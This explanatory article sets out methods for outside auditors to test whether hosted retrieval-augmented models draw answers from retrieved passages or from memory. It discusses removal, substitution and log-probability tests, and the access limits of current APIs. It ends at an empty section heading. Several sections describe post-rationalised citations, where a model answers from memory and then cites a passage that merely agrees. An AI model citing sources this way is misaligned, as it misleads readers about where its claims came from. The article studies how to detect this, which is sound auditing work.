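# Testing whether a hosted retrieval-augmented model uses its retrieved context, without access to its weights

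## What does it mean for a model to use its retrieved context?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents that a search step fetches when the question arrives. Search assistants use it with web pages, and companies use it with their own files. Without it, a model can draw only on what training stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that stay fixed once training ends. That stored knowledge goes out of date and retraining is expensive, so operators add fresh text to the model's input. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls what the weights hold parametric knowledge and what the retrieved text supplies contextual knowledge. A RAG system's answer may come from either.

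The operator first cuts a document collection into short passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, a retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best few. Software pastes these passages, called the context, into the prompt (the text the model receives) with the question and some instructions. The language model, or generator, then writes the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a small version of this with passages of about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and five passages per question. In the prompt, they instructed the model to answer only from the numbered passages, end every sentence with one passage number, and write "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient.

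The passage number at the end of a sentence is the citation. Khan and Bhuyan describe it as a promise about provenance, meaning that a reader who follows the number should find where the sentence came from. Nothing in the pipeline enforces that promise. The model generates the number like any other token, and the instruction to answer only from the passages is text in the prompt that the model may not follow. Some systems instead have the model write an answer without citations, then run a second search for documents that fit it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, class these citations as unfaithful by design, since they cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

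### One answer by two routes

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example about the capital of Germany. Suppose the retriever returns two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers that the capital is Berlin and cites document 1.

The model may have taken the city from document 1. But any model trained on a large amount of text will name Berlin without documents, so it could equally have produced the answer from its weights and then cited document 1 because document 1 agrees. This is called post-rationalisation, in which the model answers from parametric knowledge and then finds support in some shallow way, such as matching words. Matching words might also lead it to cite document 2, which contains the word "Berlin" but has nothing about capitals. A reader can catch that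 mistake, but can't tell from a citation to document 1 how the model got its answer.

"Reading" and "remembering" are shorthand for the two routes. The model uses its weights in both, since it needs them to process the passage, but the routes differ in where the particular fact came from.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) conclude in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that input and output alone cannot reveal whether a citation is faithful, and that one has to look inside the model. This is clearly right for a single answer to a single prompt. It is less clear for a set of answers to prompts that differ in a controlled way, which an auditor can collect if they can change the passages.

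### Four properties under one name

Papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, calls an answer faithful when its factual claims agree with the evidence available to the model. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calls a claim faithful when its cited source entails it with a probability of at least 0.5. Wallat and colleagues call that kind of support citation correctness, and reserve citation faithfulness for cases where the cited document also causally influenced the claim. Truth is a separate property, since an answer can be true without support in the supplied sources, or well supported but wrong because the source is wrong (*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, 2026).

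Variations on the Berlin example show how the four differ. In all but the last two rows, the context includes a passage that names Berlin as the capital.

| What the model does | Answer agrees with the passages | Cited passage supports the claim | Cited passage caused the claim | Answer is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads "the capital is Berlin", answers Berlin, cites that passage | yes | yes | yes | yes |
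| Remembers Berlin, cites the same passage | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Remembers Berlin, cites the night-life passage | yes | no | no | yes |
| Works out Berlin from "Bonn is no longer the capital", cites that passage | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Remembers Berlin, cites a passage that names Bonn as the capital | no | no | no | yes |
| Reads a passage that names Bonn as the capital, answers Bonn, cites it | yes | yes | yes | no |

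The top two rows differ only in the causal column, so any checker that only compares the text of the passage with the text of the claim must give both the same verdict. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of support corroborative. The sources that corroborate a sentence would be the same if a different model had written it, so a score based only on such support can't show how this model arrived at the sentence.

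Support is also hard to measure. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported an answer. One entailment model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a dataset of short claims and 0.53 on a dataset of long answers. AUROC is the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a product's "faithfulness score" doesn't mean much until you know which property it measures and what data it was validated on. It most likely measures agreement or support, because those are what the common tools measure.

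### The definition of a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues define the causal notion as follows. Let $A$ be the set of retrieved documents, $s$ a statement in the answer, and $c$ the claim that the statement expresses. The citation of document $a_j$ for $s$ is faithful if

1. $a_j$ is in $A$,
2. $a_j$ supports $c$, and
3. $a_j$ causally influenced $c$.

The distinction between statement and claim matters because the cited span is often very short. In one of their examples, the span is the single word "tallest", and the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A document can contain the word "tallest" without supporting that claim.

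A post-rationalised citation to document 1 meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Since causal influence is an abstract thing to test for, Wallat and colleagues derive two more concrete conditions that must hold if a citation is faithful:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same statement another way, from other evidence or from memory.
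2. If someone adds irrelevant documents to the context, the citation should not change, provided that the answer stays the same.

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition on irrelevant documents by pasting phrases from the model's answers into passages that had no bearing on the claim. They did not test the condition on altered information, presumably because it is hard to test. Suppose an auditor changes "Berlin" to "Hamburg" in document 1 and the model still answers Berlin. The model may never have used document 1, or it may have used document 1 before the edit and answered from memory afterwards, which the condition explicitly permits. Telling these apart would require knowing more about the model's internal process than Wallat and colleagues think current techniques can reveal.

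Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, define a claim as parametric if the model reports the same value after the passages have been edited to assert a different one. This can be tested from text alone. They acknowledge that a model might use a passage and still resist an edit to it, in which case the label would be wrong. Strictly, the definition identifies which source the model follows when passages and weights disagree, whereas an auditor usually wants to know which source produced the answer when they agreed. The first is good evidence about the second, but a model could plausibly rely on a passage that looks sound and reject one that names Hamburg as the German capital.

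### Why the test is an intervention

In the ordinary run the passage, the memory and the answer all agree, and no amount of staring at the agreement will show which of the first two produced the third. Something has to change. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses this as a difference between two probabilities, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who treats causes as things one could act on:

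$$\text{CAS}(d, c) = \Pr(c \mid d \text{ present}) - \Pr(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

Here $d$ is a retrieved document, $c$ is the claim, and CAS stands for counterfactual attribution score. A score of 1 means the claim appears only when the document is there, and 0 means removing the document makes no difference. An auditor who sees only text can estimate both probabilities by asking the same question many times with and without the document.

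Removing a passage is a different intervention from rewriting it. In the Berlin case, if we remove document 1, a model that had been using it will still answer Berlin from memory. A model that had been answering from memory all along will also answer Berlin, so both score about 0. If we instead change the passage to say "Hamburg", the two models may give different answers. Abbas and colleagues make the general point that deletion withdraws support from every candidate answer at once and never forces the model to choose between them.

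Asking a question with no passages shows whether a model knows the answer, but the model may not use that knowledge when it has passages. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could produce unaided. Counting every correct unaided answer as remembered would attribute all 220 to memory, but when the researchers put a false value in the passages, the model followed the passages on 191 of them.

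### Necessary passages and sufficient passages

A passage is necessary for an answer if the answer fails without it. It is sufficient if the answer survives when the model gets that passage and no other. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn both into scores. Write $C$ for the whole context, $E$ for the cited part of it, $C \setminus E$ for the context with the cited part removed, and $p(r \mid \cdot)$ for the probability that the model gives to its own statement $r$:

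$$\text{necessity} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

A large positive necessity score means that removing the cited text made the statement much less likely. A sufficiency score near zero or above means that the statement is about as likely with the cited text alone as with the full context.

Suppose a question asks about an obscure fact, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 with the full context, 0.02 without the cited passage, and 0.96 with the cited passage alone. Necessity is then about 3.9 and sufficiency about 0.01, so the passage is both necessary and sufficient. For Berlin, the three probabilities might be 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, which makes necessity about 0.01 and sufficiency 0. The passage counts as sufficient, but an unrelated passage would too, because the model gives Berlin a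 high probability whatever the context. A sufficiency result therefore means little without the answer's probability when the model is given no passage at all.

A test of necessity errs in the opposite direction, because it can miss context that the model used. Suppose again that an obscure fact is absent from the weights, but that two retrieved passages state it. If we remove either passage, the model takes the fact from the other. Neither passage is necessary, yet the answer came entirely from the context, as removing both would show.

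Repetition of this kind is common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied long visual documents such as financial reports, where a chart and a sentence often give the same figure. In about a fifth of the applicable questions from one benchmark, a required fact also appeared outside the location the benchmark listed as evidence. For questions where the input contained such a copy, they masked the listed location alone and, separately, every location where they had found the fact. Across four models, 41–56% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct when only the listed location was masked but became wrong when all the locations were. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect is large in all four. Someone who masked only the listed location would be right that these answers didn't need it, but wrong to infer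 that they didn't depend on the document.

Yuan and colleagues also point out that if A and B state the same fact, masking A, B or both cannot show which one the model read. The objection from van Dort and Heuss still applies here. An outsider may be able to establish that an answer depended on a fact in the context and still be unable to tell whether the citation names the right copy. If the model has memorised the fact, its weights act as another copy, which the auditor cannot remove.

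### Why the route matters when the answer is right

Even when the answer is the same, it matters whether a model took it from the retrieved text or from its training, partly because documents change. Suppose a shop allowed returns within thirty days when the model was trained, and still does. The model will answer thirty whether it uses the retrieved policy or relies on its training, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong can't show which it does. If the shop then cuts the period to fourteen days and updates the document, a model that uses the document will answer fourteen, while one that relies on its training will still answer thirty, quite possibly citing the new policy. Augenstein reports that retrieved text shifted models' answers less readily on facts that change over time than on facts that never change, which makes the problem worse because changing facts are the ones for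 which people most need retrieval.

A company might test an assistant on public questions, see high scores, and then connect it to the company's staff handbook. If the assistant answered the public questions from memory, which is unlikely to contain the handbook, the company has learned very little about how it will behave when it has only the retrieved passages to rely on. The assistant may also fill gaps with what most handbooks contain, and those guesses will often be right.

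Whether a model uses its retrieved context also matters to people who rely on its citations. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. This seems harmless for a reader who opens the document and can judge whether it supports the claim. But many readers do neither, and believe the answer because it cites a reputable source. The citation misleads them about where the claim came from. It can also hide disagreement, since a model that starts from a remembered answer and looks for a match may pass over a retrieved passage that contradicts it.

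We don't know how much this misleads people in practice. Wallat and colleagues cite evidence that misleading explanations can raise users' trust, but note that nobody has properly tested the effect of misleading citations. They suggest that a system should list "model memory" as a source when a statement comes from there.

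## What can an outside auditor see and change?

To test whether a model uses a passage, an auditor needs to be able to change the passage and see how the model responds. Outside auditors can often do one of these much better than the other. A developer who calls a model through an API (the interface programs use to send it requests) can write the entire context but may get back only text. Someone testing a finished search assistant may see a long list of sources but be unable to choose which ones it fetches.

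The usual terms for access mostly describe what the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sees the generated text and any metadata the service returns. Gray-box access adds some numerical output, usually log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to a few likely tokens. With white-box access, the auditor can read and change the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes. Neither "black-box" nor "gray-box" specifies whether the auditor can edit the context, so what the auditor can change has to be described separately.

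### What comes back with an answer

An outside auditor can see at least the text of the answer. RAG services usually add citations, and some add a record of what was retrieved. Google Cloud, for example, documents a response field for the sources it describes as used to ground an answer, though a listed source may have had no influence on the answer. The list is still valuable because, if a product shows only the documents it cites, the auditor can't tell which others were retrieved, and one of those may contain the same fact.

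An auditor can estimate a passage's effect by repeating runs with and without it, but the estimate is poor when the answer's probability is close to 0 or 1. In the shop's return policy example again, suppose that removing the policy document lowers the probability of "fourteen" from 0.999 to 0.98, with the remainder going to "thirty". In 50 runs with the document and 50 without, the auditor would expect about 50 and 49 fourteens, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. With log-probabilities, the auditor could see from one request of each kind that the odds of "fourteen" had fallen from about 1,000:1 to 49:1.

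### What the auditor can change

An auditor who can't access the model's weights is in the strongest position when they can write the whole context. With API access to the generator, they can paste passages into the prompt and then delete, reorder or falsify any of them. The results apply to the model under the auditor's prompt. A deployed product may use different instructions and more passages, so the auditor should use the product's prompt if the operator will share it.

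Some auditors control only the indexed documents, such as those in a company's file store. They can edit a document but can't make the retriever fetch it. If an edited policy has no effect on the answer, the model may have ignored it, or the retriever may have ranked it too low to include, possibly because of the edit. The auditor needs a record of what the retriever returned to tell which happened.

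A switch that turns retrieval off is cruder because it removes every passage at once and leaves the instructions in place. Under a prompt like Khan and Bhuyan's, which permits answers only from the passages, a model that follows instructions will decline to answer, and the auditor learns nothing about what it could answer without the passages. To find out, the auditor must also change the instructions, so the comparison varies both the instructions and the context.

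Many users of consumer search products control only the question. They can rephrase it or ask about facts that changed recently, but the service chooses which documents to retrieve.

### What a log-probability interface returns

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more, and the service picks one. A log-probability interface returns the log-probability of the chosen token and of a few of the most likely alternatives, known as the top K. In one OpenAI interface, K can be at most 20, and the service may return fewer tokens than requested, according to the reference page *Create chat completion*. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) described the same kind of output when Google introduced the feature for Gemini.

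The auditor can't see the rest of the distribution. If "thirty" is missing from a list of 20 whose last entry has a log-probability of −9, the auditor knows only that the log-probability of "thirty" is −9 or lower.

A difference between two log-probabilities is still usable, for a reason that Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out. Just before the output, the model has condensed its input into a list of numbers $z$. Each token $t$ has its own list of numbers $u_t$, and the product $z \cdot u_t$ is the token's raw score, or logit. To turn raw scores into probabilities, the model subtracts a constant that depends on all of them:

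$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_{s} \exp(z \cdot u_s)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so nobody can compute $C$ from 20 entries. But $C$ is the same for every token at that step, and it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

$$\log P(t) - \log P(s) = z \cdot (u_t - u_s)$$

This difference is the log-odds of $t$ against $s$. It equals the difference between their raw scores, even though the service doesn't return those scores. The auditor can compute it with and without a passage in the context, and take the change as the passage's effect on the choice between the two answers.

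Suppose that, with the full context, "fourteen" has probability 0.90, "thirty" has 0.09, and "I", which would begin a refusal, has 0.01. After some change to the context, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.045 and 0.505. The log-odds of "fourteen" against "thirty" are 2.3 in both cases, so the relative probability of the two periods hasn't changed, but the model has become much more likely to refuse. The log-probability of "fourteen" has dropped from −0.11 to −0.80, which on its own could be mistaken for a shift towards "thirty". The log-odds don't reflect the rise in refusals, though a refusal after a passage is removed is itself a sign that the model depended on that passage. An auditor should therefore look at both the log-probability and the log-odds.

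The method works only if both tokens are in the top K before and after the change. This is easiest to arrange when the answer is a single word from a short list. Chlenski and colleagues used classification questions for that reason and expected many more missing values with open-ended answers.

### Scoring an answer the model did not write

Several attribution methods need something that these interfaces don't provide. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) score a subset $S$ of the context by how well it supports the original answer:

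$$V(S) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r_t \mid Q, S, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the tokens of the model's answer with the full context. Each term is the log-probability the model assigns to the next token of that answer, given the preceding tokens and only $S$ as context. The answer stays fixed while the context changes. The necessity and sufficiency scores of Chuang and colleagues have the same form.

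Suppose the original answer was "Customers have fourteen days to return goods". The auditor removes the policy, and the model writes "The documents give no return period". The service returns log-probabilities for the new sentence but none for the old one, except where one of its tokens appears among the alternatives at the first step. Pan and colleagues name OpenAI and Together as services that expose the log-probabilities their method requires, but OpenAI describes a setting that covers only output tokens. With those log-probabilities, the auditor can measure the model's confidence in its new answer but can't compute $V(S)$ for the original one.

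Someone who hosts an open model can get around this by placing the original answer in the input and reading the scores of the input tokens. With Text Generation Inference, a program for serving open models, the operator has to start the server with a particular option before it will score input tokens, as developers explain in *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum. An auditor of a closed service can instead shorten the answer to one token, so that reading the scores of the alternative tokens is equivalent to scoring the fixed answer.

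### Which services return log-probabilities in late 2026

Fewer do than a year ago, and mostly for weaker models or restricted settings.

At OpenAI, the availability of log-probabilities depends on reasoning, the working text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove log-probability settings from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, so they can presumably return log-probabilities. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, so an auditor would have to test them by sending a request.

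Anthropic's Claude models don't return log probabilities. Programs written for OpenAI's interface can call Claude through a compatibility layer, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, the layer ignores the log-probability setting and always leaves the corresponding part of the response empty.

Google has withdrawn log-probabilities from newer Gemini models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A reply said this was intended for all 3.X models. A forum reply is weak evidence, but it fits another developer's report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* of an error from Google's service saying that the model did not support the feature. Google also now limits Gemini 2.5 on its developer API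 to customers who have used it before, so a new auditor may not be able to use it instead.

Because of these limits, Chlenski and colleagues had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison of open and closed models, as neither exposed log-probabilities. That is a little too broad for GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. In one developer's tests, though, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error whenever the request asked for two or more alternatives. The feature nominally worked, but the log-odds couldn't be calculated because that requires the log-probabilities of two tokens at the same position.

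An auditor who sets GPT-6.1 Terra's reasoning effort to "none" to obtain log-probabilities may be testing a configuration that a product's users never encounter, because the model reasons at medium effort by default. Log-probabilities might not help much even if they were available with reasoning on. A model that has already written "the policy gives fourteen days" in its reasoning will assign "fourteen" a probability close to 1 in the answer, regardless of where it got the number.

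### What a hosted test takes for granted

A comparison between two runs assumes that the same model produced both, but a shared model name is only weak evidence of that. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI recorded six releases or updates of it between 5 May and 24 November 2026. A model can also change under a name that looks fixed. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a fault in how they encoded images, kept the names, and recommended that customers with image inputs rerun their evaluations. That repair probably did not affect text-only audits, but a similar repair to text handling would.

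For older models such as GPT-4.1, OpenAI lists dated versions that an auditor can request by name. The default version of GPT-6 Astra has no date, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. OpenAI has also deprecated the "system fingerprint", a code in each response that was meant to reveal changes to the system running the model. Google Cloud still includes a model version in its responses.

Interfaces can also change without warning. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer reported that their code returned log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash one day and an error the next, with no change on their side. A change to the model that leaves the interface alone is harder to notice, and we can't learn from a provider's changelog how often one goes unannounced. Auditors can alternate runs with and without the retrieved passage, so that an update is less likely to fall between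 the two and be mistaken for an effect of the passage.

The auditor also assumes that the model received the context as sent. Anthropic's compatibility layer moves all system messages (those that carry the operator's instructions) to the top of the input. This would undo an experiment that tested the effect of position by putting passages in system messages at different points in a conversation. OpenAI's Agents API, a service for longer tasks, by default condenses the conversation so far in the background, a process called compaction. A passage lost this way would look just like one the model had ignored. A simple check is to remove a passage and see whether the input token count that services report with each response falls by about the passage's length. This check could miss some losses, since a provider might count the tokens before condensing them.

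Finally, repeated runs of an unchanged prompt have to vary less than the effect the auditor is looking for. Researchers often try to ensure this by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to zero. The service should then always pick the most likely token, but its arithmetic can round differently depending on how a server groups requests. When two tokens are nearly tied, that tiny difference can change which one is picked and therefore the rest of the answer. OpenAI offered a "seed" setting meant to make runs repeatable, but did not guarantee identical results and has since deprecated the setting.

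Many current models no longer accept a temperature of zero. Anthropic documents that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any value below 1. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, and Google has marked the setting as deprecated for Gemini. Anthropic's layer also ignores the seed without returning an error, so a careless auditor could wrongly believe that the runs were repeatable.

Each answer is therefore a random draw, and the auditor has to measure how much the answers vary. Suppose a model gives a certain answer half the time whether or not a passage is present. With 20 runs of each kind, the shares of runs that give this answer with and without the passage will differ by 0.3 or more about 8% of the time by chance. With 100 runs of each kind, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Anthropic's layer returns one answer per request and newer OpenAI models reject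 the setting for requesting several, so the auditor has to send the whole context again for each run.

### The least access each test needs

Chlenski and colleagues suggest a principle of least privilege for comparing models, where a measurement should use no more access to the closed model than is needed to support the claim. The table applies the same principle to tests of context use. Where the table lists the context, control of the index may be enough instead, as long as the auditor can see which passages the retriever returned.

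| Test | What the auditor must observe | What the auditor must control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check whether a cited passage supports the claim | Text, citations and the cited passages | The question |
| Ask the question with no passages | Text | A switch that turns retrieval off |
| Remove passages and compare the answers | Text from repeated runs | The context |
| Put a false fact in the passages (counterfactual substitution) | Text from repeated runs | The context |
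| Copy words from the answer into an unrelated passage (planting test) | Text and citations | The context |
| Measure the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote | Log-probabilities of generated tokens | The question |
| Remove one passage or sentence at a time and compare log-odds | Log-probabilities, with both candidate answers in the top K | The context |
| Score the original answer under many subsets of the context | Log-probabilities of a fixed text | The context |
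| Study an open stand-in model and check that it behaves like the closed one | Activations of the stand-in, and at least text from the closed model | The context of both models |
| Disable components inside the model and see what changes | Text or log-probabilities | The context and the model's internals |

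## What does removing passages reveal?

The simplest way to test whether a model uses its passages is to ask the same questions with and without them, because accuracy with passages doesn't show where the answers came from. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) tested several current models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With no documents, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 905. With correct documents in the prompt, GPT-5.6 scored about 96%. Someone who saw only that score might credit the documents for answers the model could mostly give without them.

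Accuracy can also stay the same while reliance on the passages changes. Zhou and colleagues gave seven hosted models trivia questions under two instructions. The first told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the second let it override them with its own knowledge. When the documents were correct, average accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points between the two instructions. When the documents contained a planted error, the models adopted it about 12 percentage points more often under the first instruction.

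### Comparing accuracy with and without passages

The benefit of retrieval depends heavily on what the model already knows. In *RARE* (2026), retrieval raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by 7 points on general Wikipedia questions and by up to 33 points in more specialised domains. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), which covers biomedical questions, no model gained more than 1.18 points on average across seven datasets.

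A model can use its passages and still score only one point higher with them than without them. The passages may have supplied answers that the model would have given anyway, or they may have helped on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both with and without passages. These could be the same 80 questions, or the passages could have corrected 15 answers and spoiled 15 others. The auditor should compare the two runs question by question and count the changes in each direction.

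*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a case where retrieved passages lowered accuracy overall. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was right 83.7% of the time without context and 77.6% of the time with retrieved passages. With the passages, it failed eight questions that it had answered correctly without them, and in all eight the retriever had missed the relevant passage. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without context and "Not enough information" with it.

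The model gave that reply because the prompt told it to answer only from the context. When Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages under the same instruction, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. The study was small, with one model and 37 distinct questions, but the effect was very large. Under such a prompt, a drop in accuracy after passages are removed may show only that the model followed the instruction.

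### How much of the possible gain the model recovers

A gain of 30 points means one thing if the passages could have added 40, and another if they could have added 80. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measures both by running the same questions under four conditions:

- **No evidence:** the model gets only the question.
- **Full context:** the model gets the whole long input, with the supporting passages somewhere among irrelevant ones.
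- **Retrieved evidence:** the model gets the few chunks that a retriever selects from that input.
- **Isolated supporting evidence:** the model gets only the passages that the dataset marks as supporting the answer. Xia calls this the oracle condition.

If $S$ is the score under each condition, the fraction of the possible gain that condition $c$ recovers is

$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

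Suppose a model gets 0.40 of the questions right with no evidence, 0.70 with the full context and 0.80 with the supporting passages alone. The passages alone add 0.40 and the full context adds 0.30, so the recovered fraction is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If a second model scores 0.60 with no evidence and the same as the first in the other two conditions, its recovered fraction is only 0.50.

In the first example, at least 30 of every 100 questions went from wrong to right when the model got the context, so those answers depended on it. The other 40 or so correct answers could have come from either the context or what the model learned in training, and the recovered fraction doesn't show how many came from each.

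The ratio is invalid when the isolated passages don't raise the score above the no-evidence score, because there is no gain to recover. This can happen because the model already knows the answers, or because the dataset's supporting passages omit useful surrounding text. The ratio is also unreliable when the possible gain is small. GPT-5.6 scored 0.912 on the medical questions without documents, so even perfect passages could add only 0.088. An error of one percentage point in $S_c$ would move the recovered fraction by more than 0.11. An auditor testing a strong model therefore needs questions about private or very recent documents.

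Xia tested five open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with between 8 and 24 billion parameters. Each model answered 900 questions under all four conditions, for a total of 18,000 predictions. The questions came from a synthetic dataset of invented facts and from two Wikipedia-based datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose "multi-hop" questions require facts from more than one passage. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. The ranges below cover the five models.

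| Dataset | Score with no evidence | Score with isolated passages | Fraction recovered from full context | Fraction recovered from retrieved chunks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 0.00–0.02 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.52–0.76 | 0.84–1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 0.24–0.35 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.72–0.91 | 0.54–0.64 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.19–0.31 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.37–0.61 | 0.22–0.38 |

On HotpotQA, for example, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.241 with no evidence, 0.590 with retrieved chunks, 0.733 with the full context and 0.767 with the isolated passages. Applying the formula directly to these averages gives 0.66 for the retrieved chunks and 0.94 for the full context. Xia's figures are slightly lower, at 0.64 and 0.91, because Xia computes the ratio within groups of similar questions and averages over the valid groups.

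That procedure leaves out questions an auditor would care about. For Qwen2.5-14B, 9 of the 38 HotpotQA groups were invalid, and all 9 were questions that compare two things. The model scored 0.698 on these with no evidence, compared with 0.241 on the whole dataset. So the recovered fraction excludes many of the questions that the model answers best from memory, and post-rationalisation seems most likely on those questions.

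The fraction for retrieved chunks can be low because the retriever missed the supporting passages, even if the model uses the chunks it receives. Xia's main retriever matched words and returned three chunks. With stronger retrievers that returned sixteen, the fraction for Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA rose from 0.64 to between 0.74 and 0.76. An auditor who can set the context can avoid this problem by choosing the passages.

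The results for long inputs need more caution. Xia placed the same synthetic evidence in contexts of different lengths. The fraction that Qwen2.5-14B recovered from the full context fell from 0.999 at 4,000 tokens to 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, the model recovered everything when the evidence was in the last tenth of the context, a fraction of 0.43 when it was in the tenth before that, and almost nothing when it was earlier. Xia attributes this to the difficulty of finding and using evidence in a long input.

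However, the numbers would look much the same if software had cut each input to about its last 5,000 tokens. That would keep 0.63 of an 8,000-token context, 0.31 of a 16,000-token one and 0.16 of a 32,000-token one. Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B also gave nearly identical figures from 8,000 tokens upwards, which is a little odd for different models. Xia set the input limit to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented this, so the match may be a coincidence. An auditor who saw this pattern on a hosted service should check the reported input token counts before attributing it to the model.

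### Removing, replacing or duplicating one passage

The four conditions show how a set of answers depends on the context as a whole. To find out which passage mattered, the auditor has to change passages one at a time. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave a model five retrieved passages per question, then repeated the question after removing one passage, replacing it with a related passage that didn't support the answer, or adding a second copy of it. They tested Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA only. The table gives the share of correct answers.

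| Model and dataset | Questions | Original | One passage removed | One passage replaced | One passage duplicated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 200 | 0.585 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 100 | 0.540 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 100 | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.670 |

Removing a passage shortens the prompt and moves the later passages up, and either change could alter the answer. Replacing the passage keeps the number of passages the same, and it lowered accuracy about as much as removal did, so the loss of the passage's content is the likelier cause. In a separate run of about 99 questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 0.354 whether the new passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the passage it replaced.

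As a control, Jain and Vedam ran Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA with no passages at all, and its accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.22. Removing just one of the five passages had already lowered it by 0.30. That drop was so large partly because they preferred to remove a passage that the model itself listed as used and that the dataset marked as supporting the answer. Removing an average passage would matter much less. The prompt with no passages also let the model answer from its own knowledge, while the prompt with one passage removed still required it to answer only from the context. Some of the loss after removing one passage may therefore come from the model refusing to state facts it knew.

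GPT-5.2 lost less than Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA (0.21 against 0.30). GPT-5.2 may remember more of the answers or make better use of the remaining four passages, but Jain and Vedam did not test it without any passages, a control that could help distinguish these explanations.

Duplicating a passage barely changed accuracy, but Jain and Vedam report that it still altered the model's behaviour. Their evidence is a "trace divergence" score that combines changes in the answer, the stated confidence and the passages the model lists as used. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the score was 0.074, significantly above zero. But the score can't be negative, so random variation between runs would also push its average above zero. Showing an effect of duplication would require comparing the score with the divergence between two runs of the unchanged prompt.

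### When two passages support the answer

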